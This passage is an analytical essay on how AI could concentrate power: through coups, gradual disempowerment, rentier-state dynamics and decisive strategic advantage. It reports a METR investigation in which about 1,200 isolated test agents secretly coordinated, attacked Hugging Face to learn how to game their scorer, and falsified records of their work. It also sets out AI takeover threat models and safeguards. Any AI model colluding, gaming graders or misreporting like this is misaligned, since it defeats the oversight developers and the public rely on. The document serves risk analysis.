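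The conditions for this route are easier to meet than those for the other two. The leader doesn't have to hide anybody's loyalty or build a factory, and he can defend each step as legal. His AI doesn't have to be superhuman, as long as it can do routine government work without objecting. Courts, legislators and voters can check him only while they can still enforce their decisions. The elected leader is therefore the most plausible of the three plotters, at least in countries where those checks are already weak. Davidson thinks the risk of an executive coup is very large in fairly autocratic countries such as China and Russia, though AI might mostly secure the power that rulers there already have.

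### Safeguards

Forethought proposes rules for AI developers and governments, and technical measures to enforce them. Each is meant to remove something a plotter needs.

| Safeguard | Condition it removes |
|---|---|
| AI systems follow the law and refuse to help with coups | Machines that obey illegal orders |
| Several officials share control of military AI | One person with enough force to seize power |
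| Developers log and review how staff use AI in research | A chance to insert a secret loyalty unnoticed |
| Independent auditors inspect models, training data and code | A loyalty that survives testing |
| The military uses AI from several independent developers | One compromised supplier behind the whole force |
| Defenders use powerful cyber capabilities to secure critical systems first | Military machines that a plotter can hack |
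| Governments oversee weapons research and convertible factories | A private army that nobody notices in time |
| Developers share strategic and general-purpose AI widely | Opponents with much weaker advice |
| Government AI serves no party or individual | A state workforce that a leader can turn on his rivals |

The rule about following the law is the broadest and perhaps the hardest to write. In a constitutional crisis, the president and the courts may disagree about what the law requires. If AI systems defer to a committee, the committee could use them to stage a coup. If they interpret the law themselves, a plotter with a superhuman legal adviser could search for a loophole that no human soldier would take seriously. Forethought has no complete solution. It recommends testing the systems on a huge number of unusual cases, and it suggests an off-switch for autonomous weapons that doesn't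 depend on the AI's judgement.

A more basic problem is that the people who could carry out a coup are often in charge of the safeguards. Forethought argues that safeguards would still help because, for example, a government can't change a supplier's terms of service by itself, and many leaders would seize power only if an easy opportunity came along. This is reasonable for opportunists, but a contract with an AI company seems a weak defence against a determined president with a loyal legislature.

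Some safeguards also conflict with other aims. Merging all frontier AI development into one project might slow a dangerous race and make the technology harder to steal, but it would leave nobody outside the project able to check its work. Forethought advises against merging unless other dangers make it necessary.

### Whether Claude Mythos changes the risk

The danger of exclusive access became less hypothetical in spring 2026, when Anthropic withheld its model Claude Mythos from the public because it considered the model too dangerous to release. Claude Mythos could find and exploit software vulnerabilities by itself. Anthropic gave access only to a small set of customers and to the partners in Project Glasswing, including Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase, so that they could repair important systems before attackers had similar tools.

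The argument that Mythos raises the risk of a coup is that a plot needs fewer members, and is easier to keep secret, if a few people can do what once required a large team of specialists. A small group could disrupt communications or power supplies at a critical moment in a political crisis.

But disruption alone wouldn't give plotters control of a country. The hacking route in Forethought's report depends on an army of autonomous machines that plotters can take over, and Mythos doesn't create one. It might help plotters a good deal if they already had soldiers, but otherwise they would still have to find some. The advantage may also be temporary because other developers tend to catch up, although attackers may have the same tools by then.

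Project Glasswing resembles the safeguard of securing critical systems first. It also left a private company, Anthropic, to decide who would be protected, without agreed public rules. A government that needed Anthropic's permission to defend its own networks would have lost some independence, however responsibly the company behaved. Anyone plotting to seize power would have a reason to infiltrate or pressure the company.

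### When the AI is the plotter

An AI takeover could follow much the same steps as the story of Project Prometheus, but without Reeves. The systems that designed each new generation would pass on a goal of their own instead of loyalty to him. They would still have to survive the same tests and reach the same drones, so audits and independent suppliers would help against both kinds of takeover. Sharing command among several officers would help much less against an AI takeover, because the machines could ignore all of them.

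An AI system holds no office, so it would lack one of the plotter's advantages. A president can order the army to buy robots, but an AI would have to persuade or trick someone in office into giving that order, perhaps a human plotter who thinks the AI shares his aims.

The AI's own goals would also have to last from one task to the next, and it would have to expect taking control to serve them better than obeying. Davidson expects secret loyalties to become possible before an AI's own hidden plan does. He explains in AXRP that a human plotter could have a million AI systems research how to get a model past its tests, while a model with its own hidden goal would have to work out, alone and without practice, which tests it faced and when to act.

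Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, suggested that this danger might deter human plotters, since an executive whose AI can deceive everyone else about its loyalty should wonder whether it is deceiving him too. Davidson was not convinced, because the company could leave its best tests out of the AI's training. But he conceded that a plotter would probably have to push his AI into the armed forces faster than other companies pushed theirs, and that an executive who feared losing control of it might hesitate.

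Finally, the AI systems would have to act together, and there is no reason to assume they would. Different companies train them for different purposes, and even copies of one model receive different instructions and information. An AI considering rebellion would, like Singh's officer, have to guess whether the others would join, and if it guessed wrong, its developer might shut it down.

Copies of the same model may be able to coordinate a coup more easily than military officers can, since each copy can expect the others to reason as it does. But they could still become rivals if each is trying to complete its own task and only one can succeed. A security system might also report a rebellious copy simply because that is its job.

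### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, many AI agents acted together without permission. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what happened when OpenAI tested agents on computer security tasks. Each agent was supposed to work in isolation. Mistakes in the test made some agents' tasks impossible, and many of those agents looked for ways to cheat and discovered that they could communicate with each other.

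About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board in less than a week. About 700 joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. They seem to have done this mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it into passing them.

The agents organised themselves. One sent out hundreds of assignments, and agents that received them often passed parts of the work on to others. Some agreed to experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the group. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% quickly took part.

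This is good evidence that separate AI agents can find one another, divide up work and make sacrifices for a shared project, even when their developer means to keep them apart. It weakens the argument that AI systems would be too divided to cooperate. According to METR, the agents rushed to join because they thought the research would be useful and were generally inclined to help their peers, which is a different motive from that of officers joining a winning coup, though the rush looks a little similar.

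Two findings also bear on the safeguards against coups. According to METR, the agents realised that the attack was unethical and outside their assigned tasks but joined anyway, so teaching an AI to recognise a rule doesn't guarantee that it will obey. About 7% of the transcripts METR examined also contained falsified records of what an agent had done. These falsifications were small tests aimed at the scorer, not at people, but reviewers looking for secret loyalties would depend on the same kind of record.

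The agents had a common aim, given to them by the test, and a convenient place to talk, which a plot against a state would not have. Even so, they duplicated work, came into conflict and had not found a general way to trick the scorer by 13 July, when the period under investigation ended. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the right answers, but they believed the scorer would check how they had obtained them, and they spent days trying to get around that check. METR understands that OpenAI had never implemented it.

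Breaking into a company's computers is also very different from ruling a country. The agents had no weapons, no legal authority and no way to make anyone obey. Their campaign shrank when many of them stopped running on 12 July, and Hugging Face cut off their access the next day. A government that lost control of its computers for a week would still have its soldiers and police.

A more dangerous group of agents might stay hidden inside an AI company, interfere with its monitoring and influence the training of later models, while governments came to depend on the company's products. METR's investigation does not establish how close the July agents came to the first of these steps. Its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI to read the transcripts. They did not examine the intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, which continued after 13 July. Agents that did all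 of this would still need armed machines to seize a state by force, and governments can still decide how many to build and who can switch them off.

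## Can AI concentrate power without a seizure?

A plotter has to get past soldiers and officials who might refuse to help, but people could also lose power without any plot if employers and governments gradually stopped needing them. *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit and colleagues, makes this case. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well because people steer them on purpose, by voting or choosing what to buy, and because none of them can run without human work. This dependence on human work is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

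### The economy

Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the US economy, and about 60% of national income goes to labour, a share that has been stable for more than a century. The economy therefore consists mostly of people making things for other people. A customer can buy a coffee because they earn a wage and because farmers, drivers and baristas want wages too, so none of those workers has to care about the customer.

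Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and workers moved on to other tasks. AI might compete with people at nearly all mental work, which would leave them fewer tasks to move to. Companies would have strong reasons to switch to AI. A person needs years of training, while a developer can copy an AI system for the cost of the computing. Employers also have to follow minimum wage and safety rules for people but not for software. Even the expectation of automation could speed it up. A student who thinks AI will soon do accounting has little reason to become an accountant, and a shortage of accountants gives firms another reason to buy the AI.

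Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In the milder one, people grow richer through shares or state payments but direct an ever smaller part of the economy. In the harsher one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until some can't afford necessities, even as the economy booms. In a simplified model in the paper, wages rise while automation spreads and then collapse before machines can do every task, so rising pay would be weak evidence that workers are safe.

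The harsher outcome also requires that the profits be spent on something other than people's needs. If households owned the AI companies, or governments taxed them heavily and shared out the money, people would still have plenty to spend. Whether people keep their economic influence therefore depends largely on politics.

### Culture

The paper treats beliefs, habits and works of art as competitors that spread from person to person. An idea that ruins the people who hold it tends to disappear when their community loses out to others, which roughly limits how harmful a widespread idea can be. This limit would weaken if AI systems could write, spread and respond to ideas among themselves, because an idea would no longer need healthy people to carry it.

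The paper's early example is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about them, and the text became training material for later models. Models from other companies can now behave similarly after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, and people did most of the spreading because they found it fascinating. The case therefore shows that machines can pick up a character from human culture, but not that culture can continue without humans.

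This is the hardest part of the argument to test. Culture shapes what people want, as Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge, so it is difficult to say when culture has stopped serving them.

### The state

Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army. The paper cites the historian Charles Tilly, who argued that this need pushed rulers to become more responsive. Even dictators need people willing to work in their security forces, and some have invested in schools because they wanted a skilled workforce. In South Korea and Taiwan, according to the paper, such investment helped bring about democracy two generations later.

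AI could weaken a government's financial incentive to avoid crackdowns. Suppose a crackdown makes people so unhappy that they produce 10% less. A government that gets 80% of its revenue from their work would lose 8% of its total revenue. If AI companies supplied most of the revenue and people's work supplied only 10%, the same crackdown would cost the government 1%.

Elections could continue under such a government but decide much less. Politicians might rely on AI for advice on which laws to pass, how to draft them and what existing law means. Officials can explain themselves to a parliamentary committee, but an AI system's reasoning might be too complex for the committee to follow without help from another AI.

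One objection is that governments also serve people whose labour they don't need. Pensioners do little paid work, yet many democracies treat them generously, partly because they vote. Votes can therefore protect such people, but pensioners live among workers who expect to retire themselves, so their example doesn't show that the right to vote would last if hardly anyone worked.

### How a loss in one system weakens the others

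People usually expect these systems to correct one another, as when a government regulates a harmful industry. The same connections can also do harm. For decades, tobacco companies used their profits to influence government policy and public attitudes to smoking.

Remedies for one concentration of power can also create another. If AI took most jobs and the state paid everyone an income, people could still buy food, but they would depend on the state for money, and the state would no longer depend on their taxes. If the state then restricted AI-made propaganda to protect public debate, it would gain power over what citizens read. Giving voters more direct control might restrain the state, but would leave it more exposed to anyone who could manipulate them.

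The proposals in *Gradual Disempowerment* include taxing AI revenue, requiring human oversight of critical decisions, and tracking how many major corporate decisions AI makes. The paper predicts that limits on AI's influence would serve mostly as stopgaps, because a country that adopted them could fall behind countries that didn't. It says nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

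They quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who estimates a 50% chance that humanity gradually cedes control to AI and dies out as a result. That is very high for an outcome that depends on so many steps. If it required five independent steps, each would need a probability of about 87%. The steps are not independent, since one loss makes the next more likely, but then the estimate relies heavily on the claim that they reinforce each other.

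*Gradual Disempowerment* also assumes that AI keeps improving. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, says they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. The assumption matters because advanced AI depends on chip factories, power stations and paying customers. A country with mass poverty and constant unrest might struggle to sustain these, and a long pause in AI progress would give people time to recover some influence. A slow process also gives people more chances to notice it than a coup would.

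### The comparison with oil states

Political scientists call a country a rentier state if it gets most of its income from a resource such as oil instead of from taxes on its people. In The Intelligence Curse, a series of essays, Drago and Laine argue that AI would give governments and companies similar incentives. An organisation that earned its money from AI would gain little from educating people or keeping them healthy. They think AI would break the bargain in which citizens can demand something from their leaders because leaders can't have an economy or an army without them.

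*By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, an earlier essay that became part of the series, mainly warns that people in general would lose the ability to change society while those already in power became harder to remove. It distinguishes this worry from a complaint about the gap between rich and poor, and uses "capital" to mean factories and data centres as well as money.

Today's owners might not keep their position. *Gradual Disempowerment* cites Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution with great wealth but lost power to entrepreneurs. AI could make the current elite permanent, or new owners could displace it. In either case, most people might have little say.

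Norway is the obvious counterexample to the idea that easy money corrupts a state. Mehlum, Moene and Torvik (2011) write that its high growth and low income inequality contrast sharply with many other resource-rich countries. Torvik (2009), in *Why do some resource-abundant countries succeed while others do not?*, reports that resource-rich countries grew more slowly on average over four decades, but finds the variation more interesting than the average. Nigeria and Venezuela did badly, while Norway and Botswana did well. Growth is only indirect evidence here, though, because a country can grow quickly under a government that ignores its people.

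Norway succeeded partly because of its policies. *Oil Wealth Dissatisfaction and Political Trust in Norway* (Listhaug, 2005) describes how the state brought oil wealth under political control, with a strong role in production and a tax system that guaranteed it a large share of the income. OECD's *To Benefit from Plenty* also credits Norway's policies and institutions, and gives Chile as another example, a copper producer with a very different history that also avoided the resource curse. Norway was already an established democracy when it found oil, so voters could influence how the state used the money from the start. That suggests countries should settle who controls AI income before it becomes large.

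But oil replaces only taxes. It can't teach children, treat patients or patrol streets, so the Norwegian state still needs Norwegians for that work, and it still taxes their wages. Capable enough AI could remove the state's need for both its citizens' taxes and their labour. Norway's example therefore counters the part of the argument about revenue but not the part about labour. Its oil also can't move, whereas an AI company might threaten to build its next data centre abroad if taxes rose.

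Qatar and the United Arab Emirates may be closer comparisons. Most of their workers are foreigners, and their citizens live comfortably on oil and gas revenue but have little say in government. This resembles the milder outcome in *Gradual Disempowerment*. But both had hereditary rulers before they had oil wealth, so they don't show that such wealth can destroy a democracy.

### Facial recognition and protest in China

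China provides evidence on the narrower question of whether AI already helps a government control people. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) comb combined news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 with nearly three million government contracts and the software releases of 7,837 facial-recognition companies. In one contract, a police department in Heilongjiang ordered a system that would cover at least 30 million people.

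Police in prefectures, the units of local government below the province, bought more of this technology after unrest. When a prefecture's unrest was one standard deviation (a measure of typical variation) higher, purchases in the next quarter were about 0.2 standard deviations higher. Purchases were only slightly higher just before unrest, which suggests that the police were mostly reacting to events.

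A fast-growing city might have both more protests and more money for cameras, so the researchers used the weather to isolate differences in unrest that were unrelated to such conditions. A thunderstorm can affect whether a protest takes place, but it is unlikely to affect police demand for facial recognition in any other way. An algorithm searched 18 weather measures and their combinations, along with whether unrest was happening elsewhere in China that day, for the best predictors of local unrest. Unrest explained by these predictors also led to more purchases, with an estimated effect of 0.35 to 0.38. The method divides the data at random, and the typical result over 100 different divisions was lower, at 0.24, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

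To find out whether the technology reduced later unrest, Beraja and colleagues couldn't simply compare places that had more of it with places that had less, because the police buy it where they expect trouble. They tested whether it weakened the effect of weather that favours protest. Leaving out the control variables, their equation is:

unrest = a × AI + b × weather + c × (AI × weather)

In a prefecture with an average stock of police AI, an increase of one standard deviation in protest-friendly weather raised unrest by an estimated 0.92 standard deviations (*b*). In a prefecture with one standard deviation more AI, the estimated increase was 0.69, about a quarter smaller (*c* = −0.23). Where police had bought more AI and more high-resolution cameras together, the weather's effect fell by at least half. Cameras without the AI had no clear effect.

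The estimate of a quarter is imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for *c* runs from about −0.45 to almost zero, so the true reduction could be anywhere from around half to almost nothing. The researchers also tested AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, and found no significant effect on unrest, as one would expect if policing is what matters. But that estimate, −0.04, lies within the interval for police AI, so the test doesn't clearly distinguish the effects of the two kinds of AI.

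Although the weather is random, the amount of police AI in each prefecture is not, and prefectures that buy a lot of it may have other ways of preventing protest. The researchers tested several alternatives, including past unrest, police hiring and local politicians' hopes of promotion, and none accounted for the result. Because the data on unrest come from news reports, unrest would also appear to fall if the police merely became better at keeping it out of the news. The researchers reply that Chinese censors have generally not targeted reports of local unrest, and that the results were similar for protests, demands and threats. They have published their data, so others can repeat the analysis.

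A year after buying AI, police departments hired significantly fewer people, and more of their recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. This finding is especially relevant to gradual disempowerment because it is a small, real example of a state needing fewer people to keep order. However, the departments still depended on the officers they had.

### What the AI companies gained

The contracts also helped the companies that won them. Within two years of its first police contract after a period of high unrest, a company had released about ten more software products, an increase of 49%, and about five of these were for commercial customers. Companies whose first contract came from another kind of public body under the same conditions gained less, probably because police contracts give companies access to large amounts of data that they can reuse in products for shops or offices. Beraja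 and colleagues conclude that repression and innovation can reinforce each other, but they don't claim that China's political stability rests mainly on AI, or its AI industry mainly on repression.

Police contracts may also have helped companies to sell abroad. After a first contract in a period of high unrest, companies working for the police were 3.2 to 3.9 percentage points more likely to start exporting than companies working for other public bodies. The researchers found only 176 export deals, and about 1% of the companies with such police contracts exported anything between 2014 and 2021. The estimate gives more weight to companies with many subsidiaries, which may explain why it is larger than 1%.

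The researchers worry that autocrats elsewhere could import the technology, which could help create more autocracies. For that to happen, foreign governments would have to use it against opponents, and it would have to work as well for them as it seems to in China. The export data show which companies sold abroad, but not whether protest in the buying countries then fell. The researchers describe the evidence of sales to other autocracies as anecdotal.

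The study also can't show what advanced AI would do. Facial recognition identifies people for human officers, who decide whom to arrest and can still refuse. It doesn't replace the taxpayers or soldiers the government relies on. And because the study covers local unrest in a country that was already autocratic, it can't show whether AI would weaken a democracy or save a dictator from a national uprising.

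### Market concentration in AI

A company could gain power through the market. Some parts of the AI industry are more concentrated than others. Nvidia dominates the supply of chips for training AI. Amazon, Microsoft and Google lead in cloud computing, the business of renting out computers in large data centres. Several companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, compete to build the best models. A company such as Google, which designs chips, rents out computers and trains models, may have more influence than its share of any one market suggests.

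A standard measure of market concentration adds up the squares of the companies' percentage shares. Three equal companies score about 3,300, while a market split 80%, 10% and 10% scores 6,600. One company can largely ignore the others only in the second market, and the fear that a single AI will dominate is about markets of that kind.

Large companies have an advantage because most of the cost of a model comes before the first sale. If training costs $1 billion, a company with 10 million customers has to recover $100 from each, while a rival with 1 million has to recover $1,000. The larger company can charge less, attract more customers and spend more on its next model. It can also more easily raise money for data centres that may not earn anything for years.

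Other forces work against concentration. Better chips and training methods let a newcomer match last year's best model for much less than the leader spent on it. Open-weight models make it harder for the leader to charge high prices. But even cheap models need chips and electricity, so a price war between developers may shift profits to chip and power suppliers.

Competition is also a better defence against one dominant company than against gradual disempowerment. If ten developers sell cheap AI, none of them can dictate terms to a government, but employers can replace workers even faster than if one developer charged a high price. A competition authority could therefore break up the industry and still leave most people with less bargaining power. The Delphi panel rated inequality and unemployment as a separate risk, and Saeri and colleagues report that its estimate of the chance of catastrophic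 harm stayed above 10% even with mitigations.

### From capital to political influence

*AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026), a political-science paper that has not yet been peer reviewed, argues that AI's need for computing has increased the concentration of capital and investment in fixed assets, and that this has given technology companies a stronger interest in regulatory capture. Regulatory capture occurs when an industry gains so much influence over its regulator that the regulator serves the industry instead of the public.

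The size of the assets matters because a company can't easily move a data centre or put it to other uses, so the owner loses most of the investment if a new law makes it unprofitable. Market concentration adds a second incentive to lobby. If a favourable rule is worth $1 billion to the whole industry, a company with half the market gains $500 million and could profitably spend a large sum lobbying for it. A company with 1% gains $10 million and might prefer to let others pay for the lobbying.

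AI companies that want to capture their regulators may not succeed. Regulators may resist, and companies may want opposite rules. Developers of open-weight and closed models, for example, may disagree about licensing. The paper also finds that forecasts of which jobs AI threatens differ widely, which makes it hard to predict who will lose income and press governments to respond. It concludes that AI's effects on labour and capital may strain democracy unless governments gradually adopt the policies it outlines.

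### Observed and projected links

The evidence is much stronger for some links in this chain than for others.

| Link | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Police use AI to limit protest | Observed, but the size of the effect is uncertain | Facial recognition in China (Beraja and colleagues) |
| Police with AI hire fewer people | Observed in one country | The same study |
| Police contracts help AI companies to innovate and export | Observed in one industry | The same study |
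| Governments with resource income neglect their citizens | Observed in some countries but not in others | Nigeria and Venezuela, compared with Norway and Botswana |
| AI's computing needs concentrate capital | Observed | *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* |
| AI companies capture their regulators | Projected, with precedents in other industries | The tobacco industry's influence on policy |
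| AI replaces most human work | Projected | Kulveit and colleagues |
| Governments live mainly on AI income and stop serving people | Projected | The Intelligence Curse |
| Culture develops without people | Projected | Kulveit and colleagues |
| Losses in all three systems become permanent | Projected | Kulveit and colleagues |

In all observed cases, people still do most of the work. The argument for gradual disempowerment depends on what institutions would do if that changed, and no country has been in that position. An early sign would be a lasting fall in labour's share of national income, especially if the share of government revenue that comes from wages fell with it. People could see in those figures a growing dependence on AI income while voters could still decide who controls it.

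## Could control extend to a region or the world?

A coup or a slow loss of influence could leave one country under a single operator's control, but other countries would still have their own armies, factories and AI. To control them too, the operator would need a lead that grows faster than rivals can copy it, and a way to turn that lead into economic or military power. It would also need a way around nuclear weapons, which let even a much weaker country do ruinous damage to an attacker. Dominating a region might take less, because a supplier can pressure countries that depend on it without invading them.

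### Bostrom's argument for a decisive lead

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argued that a single AI project could gain a decisive strategic advantage. He compared the leading project's head start over its nearest rival with the time an AI would take to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. A rival six months behind would go through nearly all of a ten-year rise alongside the leader, but if the rise took a month, the leader would finish before the rival started.

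The leader would then have to use its advantage. The United States had the only nuclear weapons for four years after 1945 and did not conquer the world. It proposed international control of the weapons. According to Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, the plan collapsed when Stalin realised the West could easily outvote him on the Security Council. The same article reports that Bostrom thinks many of the reasons for human restraint would not apply to an AI. For example, an AI might be willing to stake everything it has on an even chance of doubling it, which few people would do.

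That part of the argument concerns an AI acting for itself. A president who controlled the same AI would still have human reasons for caution, though ambitious rulers have sometimes ignored them.

The size of the lead needed also depends on what everyone else has. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology that could have dominated the world in the year 1000 might not be enough to do so today.

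### How a small lead could grow

Suppose a developer is four months ahead of its closest rival and both double their AI's capability every four months. The leader's AI would always be twice as capable as the rival's, even after both had improved a thousandfold.

Now suppose the leader starts doubling its capability every two months and keeps this up for a year, while the rival continues as before. The leader doubles six times and the rival three times:

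ratio after a year = 2 × 2⁶ / 2³ = 16

At its old pace, the rival would need another 16 months to get where the leader already is.

This result depends on the difference in speed and on how long the difference lasts. The original four-month lead contributes only a factor of 2. If the rival could copy whatever the leader could do four months earlier, the ratio would stop rising at 4, however long the leader kept up its new pace. The example isn't a forecast. Capability has no agreed unit, and an AI that scores 16 times higher on some measure wouldn't necessarily give its owner 16 times the power.

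### How long leads last today

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines more than 50 benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Seventeen models led the index between February 2024 and June 2026, and their median time at the top was about seven weeks. Before that, GPT-4 had led for 352 days.

Developers can stay ahead for longer than their models do. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days and then its o1 led for another 98, so OpenAI led for 194 straight days. Some models also took the lead by margins too small to be statistically significant. And a developer may have a better model that it hasn't released, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos.

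The gap between the leading models and their followers is better evidence about copying. Epoch AI has measured this gap for open-weight models and for Chinese models. Two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), have tested individual models. AISI's results are in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also includes a cyber result from October 2026.

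| Comparison | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Best open-weight models behind closed ones, January–May 2026 | 4 months on average, or 6 on a stricter test | Epoch AI |
| GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| Its successor GLM-5.3 on cyber tasks | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |
| Chinese models behind US ones since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 | Epoch AI |
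| DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model | About 8 months | CAISI |

These five findings agree fairly well, though they are not all independent, because the best open-weight models are mostly Chinese. If capability doubled every four months, a seven-month lag would mean a ratio of about 3.4, well short of 16.

It is less clear whether the gap is growing. Epoch AI found that open-weight models were three months behind on average up to October 2025, so the general gap has widened slightly since then. It also warns that these models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, which would make the true gap larger than measured. On cyber tasks, AISI found that the gap had narrowed from between six and ten months in 2025. It adds that this can't be used to predict whether open-weight models will match the more recent jumps by Mythos and GPT-5.5.

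The US has far more computing power than China, but this has evidently given it a lead of only months in AI. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* puts the US advantage in AI computing at roughly 16 to 1 and China's lag at six and a half months. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that in 2025 Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI together.

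One explanation for how close Chinese models are to the leader is distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a better one. Anthropic attributes the closeness to talent, loopholes in chip export controls and large-scale distillation. It competes with Chinese developers and wants tighter controls, so it has an interest in that explanation, and several of those developers deny relying on distillation. If distillation does explain the small gap, the leader could widen it by making its models harder to copy. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Tom's Hardware, November 2026) reported that new limits on rented chips and on distillation might increase the lag to nine months.

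Other advantages may not make up for China's lack of chips. Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that China's large electricity supply can't replace advanced chips and that most top Chinese-born researchers in the United States have stayed there. AI Futures Project expects a US lead to prove decisive if AI progress is fast, but accepts that China would be in a strong position if AI progress sped up sharply only in the 2030s.

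### Whether AI research is speeding itself up

For the ratio to reach 16, the leader would need a way to speed up that its rival couldn't get. The one most often suggested is AI that does AI research, with each model helping to build a better one.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), which two METR researchers wrote with seven other economists, distinguishes feedback loops from self-sustaining acceleration, which people often confuse. A feedback loop exists whenever a system's output later becomes an input to it, as when engineers use an AI to write code for its successor. Acceleration is self-sustaining only if AI alone can keep speeding up progress, without any growth in human labour or computing power. The two researchers write in a METR note that conflicting definitions of self-improvement have caused a lot of confusion.

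A feedback loop accelerates if each gain in capability speeds up research more than it makes the next gain harder. Suppose each doubling of capability makes research 1.5 times as fast but makes the next doubling 1.2 times as hard. Each doubling then takes 80% as long as the one before (1.2 / 1.5), so if the first takes 4 months, the next two take 3.2 and about 2.6. With the two numbers swapped, they take 5 and 6.25 months.

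Both versions begin with a four-month doubling, so no one can tell from the current speed of progress which is true. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) reaches the same conclusion with a fuller model. In that model, AI research can become self-amplifying before anyone sees progress accelerate, progress can be rapid without being self-amplifying, and increasing difficulty can later end a self-amplifying period.

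The paper also finds that when organisations share improvements, the whole field can become self-amplifying even if no single developer is. A developer that stopped sharing to pull ahead would then risk losing much of its own acceleration, so this kind of growth is a poor basis for one AI dominating everyone.

AI progress has sped up, but the timing suggests that new training methods are responsible at least as much as AI improving itself. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index grew almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. The change roughly coincided with reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and with greater use of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards.

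Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company is delegating a growing share of AI development to AI and that this is speeding up its work. It also says that AI can't yet design its own successor without people and that reaching that point isn't inevitable. The company's results suggest that a feedback loop exists, but none of them shows that it is self-sustaining. Rivals can also use AI in their research, so the loop widens the gap only if the leader has better tools or more chips to run them on.

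### Outgrowing the rest of the world

A technical lead has to become some other kind of power before it can dominate countries. One way would be through economic growth. Imagine a country that produces 25% of the world's output and grows by 30% a year while everyone else grows by 3%. Its output relative to the rest of the world starts at 1/3 and is multiplied by 1.30/1.03 each year. At 90% of world output the ratio is 9, so

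(1/3) × (1.30/1.03)ᵗ = 9

and *t* is about 14 years.

Small changes to the story alter that date a great deal.

| Assumption | Result |
|---|---|
| The rest of the world grows by 3% | 90% after about 14 years |
| The country starts with 50% of world output | 90% after about 9 years |
| The rest of the world copies enough to grow by 15% | 90% after about 27 years |
| The rest of the world copies enough to grow by 25% | 90% after about 84 years |
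| The country's boom lasts only three years, then it too grows by 3% | Its share stops at about 40% |

The result depends on the size of the gap between the two growth rates and on the gap lasting 14 years. In that time the leader's economy would become about 40 times larger. By comparison, output per person in the most advanced economies has grown by about 2% a year since 1900, according to Coefficient Giving. The same organisation, then named Open Philanthropy, published *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, which calls growth of 30% a year "wholly unprecedented" but plausible by 2100, though far from certain.

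Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) offers a reason why growth rates might diverge. If AI and robots could do all human work, a country could spend its output on more workers, who would produce more output, which would buy still more workers. Larger economies would then grow faster. The analysis uses the equation

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is the starting output and *k* is a constant. In this equation, a country's growth rate is proportional to its size. If one country is twice as large as another and starts with 4% growth, the smaller one starts with 2%. Twenty years later the first has grown fivefold and the second by two-thirds, so the ratio between them has risen from 2 to 6. After 25 years the equation gives the larger country infinite output, so it can only describe a limited period. Forethought acknowledges that most economists don't expect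 AI to accelerate growth significantly.

Trade weakens the argument. If size determines growth and the other countries trade with one another, they act as a single economy with 75% of world output and outgrow the leader. A country would therefore need more than half of world output before it could pull away alone. Forethought thinks the United States could get there, because Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution and a similar rise would take the US to about 70%. The US share is 25%, so it can't rise eightfold, but it would reach 73% if US output grew eightfold relative to everyone else's. Together, the United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output.

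No country makes everything it needs. The United States depends on the Dutch company ASML for the machines that make advanced chips, and if the United States cut off trade, it would have to rediscover much of what ASML knows. Forethought thinks a leading country might accept a temporary loss, since an economy that doubled every year would soon recover, or might gradually stop trading with its partners.

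The objection Forethought takes most seriously is that other countries could copy the leader's technology. China and Japan grew quickly in the 20th century by adopting technology that others had invented. AI companies would also want to sell abroad. A German manufacturer, for example, could pay for American AI to show its workers how to build better robots, which would then be on German soil. To stop this, the leading government would have to block profitable sales by its own companies, year after year. Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a concerted effort to stop technology from spreading. It suggests that a group that had seized the country in a coup could force this policy through, or that a bloc of allies could agree to exclude authoritarian states.

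A bloc that outgrew everyone else could then split in the same way. Suppose 100 people have equal shares of the economy, and 51 of them join together and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. Fear of this might keep the first group from forming, though a shared ideology could hold it together. Even if the bloc lasted, its control would not amount to control by one country unless one member could command the others.

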